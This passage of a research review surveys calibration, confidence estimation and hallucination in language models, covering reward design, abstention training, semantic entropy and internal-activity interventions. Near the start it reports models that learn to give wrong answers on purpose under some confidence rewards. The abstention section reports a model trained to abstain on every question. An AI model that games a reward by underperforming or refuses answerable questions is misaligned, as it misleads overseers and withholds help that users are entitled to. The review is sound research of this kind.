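| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With either of the last two rewards, a model that has a 20% chance of being right gets more reward on average by giving a wrong answer on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found this behavior in practice. On the hardest questions in a reading set, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 21.0% right when trained for correctness alone, 9.6% with the doubled Brier penalty and 2.0% with the logarithmic one. Both rewards reduced its accuracy almost to zero on one collection of mathematics problems. The reward used by Damani and colleagues kept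 accuracy close to the level reached by training for correctness alone.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers tested the trained model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

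| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Right, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

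The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. But if the model answers every question, 37.9% of its answers are false, compared with 37.0% after training for correctness alone. Its confidence does now separate right answers from wrong ones, so a system that withheld the least confident answers should make fewer false statements. The experiment did not count false statements when the model answers only a fixed share of the questions. On the other question sets, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

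According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did so on six of the seven datasets, but on HotpotQA, rewarding correctness lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model was already overconfident and its accuracy rose towards its confidence.

Another variant started from the model trained for correctness and applied the Brier penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08, with an accuracy of 62.0%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Much like the model in the second row of the opening example, it was about right in its average confidence but could hardly tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

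### Reward models that favor confidence

This training needs reference answers, which many ordinary requests do not have. Chatbot developers often use a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low one to a second copy. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected the response.

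Their first remedy retrains the reward model $R$ on such copies with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y^+,\text{high})-R(y^+,\text{low})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y^-,\text{low})-R(y^-,\text{high})\bigr).$$

Here $y^+$ is a response that people preferred, $y^-$ is one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence in preferred responses and to low confidence in rejected ones.

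The second remedy leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its output during training:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(q-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence statement, and $\bar r$ is a running average of earlier scores. If a response scores one point above the average, stating 90% adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below the average, the signs are reversed. The adjustment is linear in $q$, so, like the absolute difference, it favors extreme confidence over an accurate 60%. Both remedies also rely on human preferences, which may differ from the truth.

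On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary training with a reward model. The first remedy lowered it to 0.121 and the second to 0.046. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%, and the AUROC between 0.56 and 0.58. The model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but was no more useful for identifying false answers.

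Li, He and colleagues later tested the first remedy on two question sets in *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026). Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.265 before any of this training, 0.309 after ordinary training with a reward model, and 0.268 after the remedy. In their comparison, the remedy prevented most of the increase in calibration error but did not make the model better calibrated than it was at the start.

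### Calibration results from 2026

Li and colleagues achieved much better calibration with their own method, which trains a model's stated confidence to match a target calculated from ten sampled answers. For Mistral-7B, the calibration error fell from 0.273 to 0.078 and the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73, while accuracy barely changed (69.6% to 69.5%). The model gave about as many false answers as before, but its stated confidence better distinguished them from correct ones.

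*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agree, rather than by a number the model states. The reward favors agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. The average calibration error on four datasets fell by up to 57% compared with the base model, and the AUROC rose by up to 12%, with competitive accuracy.

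Training for accuracy and training for calibration can interfere with each other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves that, if confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, the two goals pull an overconfident model's parameters in partly opposite directions. The proof supports training for them separately. Reinforcement learning also has few lower confidence values to reward when a model always states a confidence near 100%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a supervised stage first, with examples spread over the whole range of confidence. This stage improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers in five reinforcement learning methods, without reducing accuracy.

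### Training models to abstain

Other methods score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, since answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

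The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and an abstention, a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher than the wrong answers.

The results below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, which the model answered from memory. R-Tuning is an older, supervised method. For this comparison, researchers changed the reference answer to "I don't know" for every training question that the model failed in all 256 attempts. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

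| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Correctness reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning reduced false answers only by making the model answer fewer questions, since the answers it still gave were wrong as often as before. TruthRL cut false answers by more than 30 percentage points and right answers by only about one point. However, the share of questions the model answered fell from 85% to 52%, and the model without this training might also have done better if it had given only its most confident answers.

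Training models to abstain is hard to control. According to *KARL* (2026), models can abstain so often early in training that every response in a group is an abstention, which makes all the rewards equal and stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model abstained 41.0% of the time. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, the training did not reduce hallucination, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to have an effect.

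Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the threshold scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues. They put a different threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

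They had more success when the model stated a confidence and a separate rule withheld the answer if this was below the threshold. To train it, they averaged a rescaled threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, so the averages for a stated confidence $q$ are

$$\text{right: } q+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad \text{wrong: } -q+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=-q^2.$$

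Damani and colleagues used this same reward. After the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, its calibration error on factual questions matched those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025, although the smaller model answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

### False answers at equal coverage

A low rate of false answers can be misleading if a model rarely answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer false answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

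They therefore compare methods at the same coverage $c$. If $r_0$ is the share of wrong answers when the original model answers everything, the share of wrong answers among those given is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the third row of the opening example, $r_0$ is 0.4, $c$ is 0.5, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0 and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 30/50. This gives $r$ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 10 false answers out of 50.

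The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained. When the original model's least confident answers were withheld instead, 84.6% of them were wrong, with confidence measured by how much the meaning of its sampled answers varied. The trained model was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain. Its advantage came from answering better, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1 percentage points.

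If the gain comes from better answers, training for correctness alone and withholding uncertain answers afterward should work just as well. Zhang and colleagues estimated confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity for answers marked right or wrong. Each row of the table gives the share of given answers that were wrong, at the same coverage (share of questions answered) as the abstention method in the first column. UCPO is a newer method whose reward changes during training.

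| Coverage set by | Abstention training | Original model with probe | Model trained for correctness, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Withholding the original model's least confident answers worked better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Its lead over TruthRL is less certain. Against TruthRL trained with three versions of its reward, withholding won 17 of 27 comparisons by an average of 1.5 points, and the whole lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B. Withholding also lets a user change the coverage (the share of questions answered) by moving the confidence threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstention usually changed its coverage by less than five points.

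This is the best evidence from 2026 on how to reduce false statements without answering fewer questions, and it suggests that better calibration is only a secondary factor. Training for correctness lowered the share of wrong answers in 81 of 90 comparisons where the models answered the same share of questions. It often also made the model's own confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though retraining the probe largely reversed this.

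### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A trained confidence estimate may fail on subjects that the training did not cover. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, and the test questions came from topics outside the training set.

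The target was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The researchers compared the predictions with this accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors one option, right or wrong. For $M$ options and an answer distribution with entropy $H$, consistency is

$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

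The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because it was taken from the models' own statements before training and from a probe afterward.

Whether the probe had learned to predict accuracy or consistency depended on the subject. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were less similar, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across individual questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to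 the training data.

Yax and colleagues suggest that on questions similar to its training data, a model learns how accurate it is on particular topics, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, it has to rely on how strongly it prefers one answer. This is useful because a competent model's strong preferences are usually right, but a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, with the same internal signs as for a fact it knows. In the medical test, the predicted accuracy was high for many such questions, and no prediction fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although the model's real accuracy on some questions was close to zero.

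A threshold on confidence measured by agreement among repeated answers would remove many scattered guesses but let through errors the model repeats when asked again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Li and colleagues train the model to state more confidence in repeated errors than in scattered ones. When all ten sampled answers to a question are wrong, their method trains the model to state 25% if the answers are identical and 0% if they are all different. This difference makes sense if the number reflects what the model believes, as they intend, but a user who wants to avoid false answers would need 0% in both cases.

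Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason may detect more of their own errors. The training they used also left the models unable to answer questions, so it could not affect how many false answers the models gave. When a model is consistently wrong, its confidence may not indicate the error. Finding the error would then take outside evidence, such as a reliable document or a record of the model's past mistakes on similar questions.

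## Whether false statements come with high or low confidence

If overconfidence is the main cause of hallucination, false statements should often come with high confidence. If models instead hallucinate because they guess when they lack knowledge, false statements should come with low confidence, or change when the model answers the same question again. Both predictions have some support, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

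Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, so they are evidence of overconfidence only when there are more of them than calibration would predict. For example, if a calibrated model answers 500 questions with 95% confidence and another 500 with 30% confidence, about 25 of the confident answers and 350 of the unsure ones will be false. About 7% of its false answers will then have been given with 95% confidence.

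### How the choice of measure changes the result

In an invented example, someone asks a model who designed a lighthouse, and the model gives a false answer, "The architect was Thomas Hale." The six tokens, including the full stop, have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.99, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.99. Researchers then sample ten more answers. Two name Hale, and the other eight name eight different people.

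| Measure of confidence | Value |
|---|---|
| First token ("The") | 98% |
| Stated confidence | 90% |
| Average per token (geometric mean) | 74% |
| Token that begins the name ("Thomas") | 30% |
| Share of sampled answers that name Hale | 20% |
| Probability of the whole sentence | 16% |

The model looks nearly certain judging by the probability of its first token, but very unsure judging by its answers when the question is repeated. The average probability per token is high because four of the six tokens are easy to predict, and a wordier sentence would usually raise it further. The probability of the whole sentence can understate the model's confidence, because a model that is certain of its answer may still split the probability among many wordings.

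### Higher uncertainty where models hallucinate

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, compared hallucination with the entropy of the next-token distribution in four image-captioning models. They checked by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions per model suited the picture. The table gives the share of unsuitable verbs at three of the six entropy levels.

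| Captioning model | Entropy up to 0.8 | Entropy 2.4 to 3.2 | Entropy above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0% | 12.9% | 31.0% |
| Att2In | 0% | 6.6% | 22.0% |
| BUTD | 0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| Transformer | 3.0% | 8.8% | 43.8% |

A model that described tables from Wikipedia showed a similar pattern. Human judges rated 99.0% of its most certain sentences as faithful to the table, 78.9% of those in the middle, and 41.3% of the least certain. The least certain sentences were also much less fluent, so some tables may have been harder to describe, which would explain both the uncertainty and the errors.

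Xiao and Wang split the entropy into a part for the tokens that would be false in the context, $\mathcal{V}_h$, and a part for all the others:

$$H=-\sum_{v\notin\mathcal{V}_h}p(v)\log p(v)-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_h}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The second sum is large when several false tokens each have a moderate probability. But a single false token with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to it, so entropy cannot detect false statements to which the model assigns a probability close to 1.

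They also compared the predictions of several separately trained copies of each model. If every copy gives each of three words a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10 and the copies agree completely. If each copy instead puts 98% on a different word, the average prediction is the same, but 0.99 of the 1.10 comes from disagreement between the copies. This disagreement, which measures uncertainty that comes from the model rather than from the data, had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with hallucination in captions. The rest of the entropy had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.30. Both correlations are weak, but the one for disagreement is stronger.

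Their remedy is a form of beam search that penalizes uncertain text, which reduced hallucination but somewhat lowered standard quality scores. This search works in the opposite direction to label smoothing, because it steers the output towards text the model is more confident about. Van der Poel and colleagues relied on the same link between uncertainty and hallucination when they subtracted the language prior only at uncertain steps.

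Results are similar for machine translation. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) compared ways of finding hallucinations among 1.3 million German–English translations of the kind of text the model had been trained on. The best method that did not need a human translation was the model's average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean in the lighthouse example. Low values indicated hallucinations about as reliably as COMET, a quality measure that compares the output with a human translation.

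Most hallucinations also changed considerably when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network and translated the same sentence again. They did this ten times for each of 200 low-confidence translations and used a quality-estimation program to choose the best version. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. Translations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair.

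Their way of collecting examples may exaggerate the link with low confidence. Nobody could check 1.3 million translations by hand, so professional translators labelled 3,415 that at least one detection method had flagged. One of these methods flagged translations in which the model had low confidence, so a hallucination with high confidence entered the collection only if another method flagged it. Low confidence is also far from proof of a hallucination, since most of the translations that Dale and colleagues flagged for low confidence were not hallucinations.

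*Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that two language models were slightly less confident when they contradicted themselves in long stories. Passages that contradicted other parts of the story had an average entropy of 1.28 bits in both models, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 bits for the whole text.

### Answers that change from sample to sample

Token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separated the two by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups,

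$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$, which researchers can estimate from the share of samples with that meaning. It is zero if all ten answers agree. In the lighthouse example it is 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten different answers.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers, reached 0.691. The model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true reached 0.698.

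These results support the view that many false answers are guesses. All the models in this comparison were post-trained, so the finding is not limited to base models. Still, an AUROC of 0.79 means that if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one looks more certain about a fifth of the time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Yax and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained to predict their own accuracy.

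*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD questions were identical in all ten samples. The share of consistent errors would be higher if it included false answers that were worded differently but meant the same thing. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, which makes false answers easier to detect but not necessarily rarer.

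### Questions with no right answer left to give

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately made models uncertain. They asked for more facts than exist, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings, or for facts about invented people, such as 25 manga by a nonexistent artist. After a model has listed the real colors, it can only stop, repeat itself or make something up.

The researchers compared models in the Pythia family, which differ in size but had the same training data. On questions about invented people, models with fewer than a billion parameters made up about 15% of their answers, and larger ones made up over 30%. The smaller models repeated themselves more. None of the models abstained. Instruction tuning also tended to replace repetition with hallucination, and so did using random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

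This is good evidence that missing knowledge leads to hallucination, because the researchers controlled whether a true answer was available. But it doesn't show that the models gave their false answers low probabilities. Ivgi and colleagues note that a model's output probabilities may not reflect its uncertainty, because once the model falls back on a certain behavior, the tokens that fit that behavior can become very likely. In a list of manga titles, for example, another plausible title may be almost certain to come next. A guess caused by missing knowledge can therefore look confident, so a confident false statement isn't necessarily caused by overconfidence.

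### Confident errors about facts a model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for false answers that neither missing knowledge nor low confidence could explain. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling.

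The researchers then asked the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the prompt contains a few spelling mistakes. When a model now answered wrongly, the researchers measured its confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy.

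To decide what counted as certain, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\bigl(\text{wrong answers above }t+\text{right answers below }t\bigr)$$

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers lay above the threshold, though an answer could exceed it without being nearly certain. For the base version of Mistral in the child setting, the threshold on the first token's probability was 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more.

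The same questions tended to cause confident errors in both settings, so the errors were not random noise. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error in either setting did so in both. Equally large random selections of wrong answers overlapped by 4%. Having the model abstain when its confidence was below a threshold left many of these errors in place, whichever measure of confidence the researchers used.

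The experiment by Simhi and colleagues shows, as intended, that such errors exist. It doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that the models knew and wrote prompts that made them fail. The prompt about Alice and Bob also states that guessing is better than not answering. The models were less consistent than their confidence suggests. Samples from one prompt might all agree, but changing the setting was enough to turn a reliable right answer into a wrong one. Asking the question in several ways could reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling from a single prompt misses.

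Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability a model gives to the right answer when it begins a wrong one, by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer. In one example, the accepted names of Saint Basil's Cathedral had a combined probability of 50%, but this was split between "Saint", "St" and other first tokens, none above 24%. A wrong token, "Mos", had 31%, so greedy decoding chose it.

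Yeom and colleagues call a hallucination a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a combined probability of at least 20%. Among instruction-tuned models, commitment failures rose from 16% of hallucinations in the smallest models to 41% in Qwen with 72 billion parameters and 47% in Llama with 70 billion. They conclude that larger models often hallucinate even though they have the right answer available.

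These percentages probably overstate the effect. In about four fifths of the cases, the model's answer began with a token that could also begin the right answer. For example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the right answer was Adam Smith, so the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. Cases where the model began with a token that didn't fit the right answer are clearer evidence, but they made up only 3% to 10% of hallucinations.

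In those clearer cases, the wrong token had an average probability of 0.57 in the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 0.49 in the largest Llama model. In base models of all sizes, the average was about 0.30. Post-training seems to have raised the probability of these wrong tokens, but they were still far from certain.

### Near-certain errors before and after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, attribute most confident errors to post-training. (Qingjia Huang is not the Huang who studied label smoothing.) They gave about 22,000 factual questions to five models before and after post-training and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted an answer as near-certain if its confidence was at least 95%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts, and each cell gives the base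 model's figure first.

| Model | Near-certain errors | Share of wrong answers that were near-certain | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.9% → 10.5% | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.4% → 12.8% | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 0.4% → 4.9% | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 0.6% → 4.8% | 3.2% → 10.5% |
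| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 1.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 23.5% |

A calibrated model would get at most 5% of its near-certain answers wrong. All five base models met this standard, so their few confident errors are no more than a calibrated model would make. None of the post-trained models met it, which is evidence that they are overconfident.

Even after post-training, at least five out of six wrong answers had a confidence below 95%, though many were not far below it. The post-trained Mistral-7B was right 41.6% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.378. If it was overconfident at every level, as the paper's plots indicate, its average confidence was about 79%. Its wrong answers must then have averaged at least 65%, since its right answers could not have averaged more than 100%. This confidence is averaged over tokens, so the model's confidence in the facts themselves may have been lower,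 as in the lighthouse example.

The post-trained models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models, so confidence and false answers rose together. This fits the claim that overconfidence causes hallucination, but the prompts also differed. The base models' prompts included a few worked examples, while the post-trained models' prompts used their chat format.

A further test separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. The base Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors, while the post-trained model made 637 in the chat format but only 108 with the base model's prompt. By Huang and colleagues' own counts, dropping the chat format removed 85% of the increase for this model, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B, though they attribute most of the increase to the changed parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found a much smaller effect of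 the chat format on multiple-choice questions.

Many near-certain errors also recurred under repeated sampling. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models kept giving the same false name. The sampling method partly explains this, because the researchers used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which always picks a token with a probability of 0.9 or more.

They also report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in post-trained models. This conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues, who obtained 0.78 or better in each of three families of post-trained models. Differences in sampling may partly explain this, since removing unlikely tokens makes samples agree more often.

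### Stated confidence in recent models

For the newest commercial models, most of the evidence concerns stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. In the test condition with buried evidence, about half of the wrong answers with ratings were rated above 80, according to the provisional corrected scoring. The share depends on the scoring method, but every method left a substantial number of confident errors.

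*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from hallucinations. In one DeepSeek configuration, average confidence was almost the same for both. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when they judged whether a text contained a hallucination. However, a model that is overconfident when judging texts might not be overconfident when answering questions.

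The tone of an answer is a rougher guide. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that they should have refused or questioned, including some about things that do not exist. Confident fabrications made up 66% of all hallucinations. Models that hallucinated less were more likely to say that something was wrong before going ahead anyway, but with only 17 models this correlation (−0.46, $p=0.06$) could be due to chance.

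These results show that recent models often present false statements to users with confidence. The models may still have been uncertain internally, because a model's stated confidence often differs from its token probabilities.

### Changing confidence inside a model

Researchers can test causes more directly by changing a model's internal activity. The result is evidence about hallucination only if the change can affect the model's answer, and in several recent experiments the change could not.

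Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude tends to refuse questions by default, and that an internal signal for a "known entity" can switch this tendency off. If the signal responds to a familiar name about which the model knows very little, the model may answer when it should have refused. Misplaced confidence would then lead directly to a false statement. Similarly, when Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal confidence, the model declined to answer more or less often. In both cases, the signal affects whether the model answers, but the answer is wrong because the model lacks the knowledge.

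In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence stated by two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one before the rating. They used the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence to identify which internal components had raised its confidence in the wrong answer. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of this increase.

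They then computed the average difference $v$ between a component's activity after the false answer and after the true one, and subtracted a multiple of it whenever the model rated an answer:

$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha v$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, Llama's calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.570 to 0.020. The number of false answers did not change, because the model had already answered. Calibration was best at $\alpha=0.6$, but the confidence was more useful at $\alpha=0.5$, where the calibration error was 0.063. The Brier score, which also takes into account how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, was 0.146 at $\alpha=0.5$, better than the 0.161 at $\alpha=0.6$.

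*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* also changed stated confidence without changing the answers. Adding or subtracting one direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B varied its average stated confidence on mathematics problems between 18% and 86%. The answers stayed the same because the model solved the problems in a separate run without this change. When it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same run, stronger changes made it less accurate.

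The same study contains evidence that models' internal activity often reflects uncertainty about answers they get wrong. A probe used Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity before the model answered to predict how often it would be right in 50 attempts. On new questions, the predictions explained up to 55% of the variation in how often it was right. The model was never asked how confident it was, so the predictions did not depend on what it would have said.

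Switching off parts of the network while a model answers comes closer to a test of hallucination. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contribute to confident errors. They switched off a few heads, typically six to eight, in three models on multiple-choice questions and compared the result with temperature scaling, which leaves the chosen answers unchanged.

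| Model and questions | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, heads off | Wrong answers, temperature scaling | Wrong answers, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 0.056 | 0.038 | 43.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general (MMLU) | 0.057 | 0.049 | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 0.062 | 0.052 | 31.7% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B, medical | 0.060 | 0.038 | 51.3% | 51.5% |

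Calibration improved in all four cases, but the share of wrong answers fell in two and rose in the other two. For Llama on the general questions, accuracy varied between runs by several times the apparent gain. The method mainly changed how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

Switching off all the heads that supported confident errors, and no others, reduced Llama's accuracy on the general questions from about 60% to 20% and made its calibration much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost as much damage, so the drop may only show that the model cannot work without that many heads, rather than that the same heads also produce right answers.

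To find where near-certain errors form, Huang and colleagues converted the activity at each layer of Mistral-7B into a prediction of the next token. The wrong token had almost no lead until the last 15% of the layers, where its score moved more than 4 points ahead. A 4-point lead makes a token about 55 times as probable as its rival. Near-certain right answers formed in much the same way, so these intermediate predictions gave no early warning of an error, though a trained probe like the one for Qwen might.

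One paper traces overconfidence to direct preference optimization (DPO), which can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit. Its remedy caps the gap at a level that depends on how uncertain the model is. In tests with Mistral-7B, this method produced up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors than ordinary DPO, a difference of 850 answers. An error whose confidence drops from 96% to 94% no longer counts as near-certain but is still false, so users would avoid it only if the system withheld answers below 95%.
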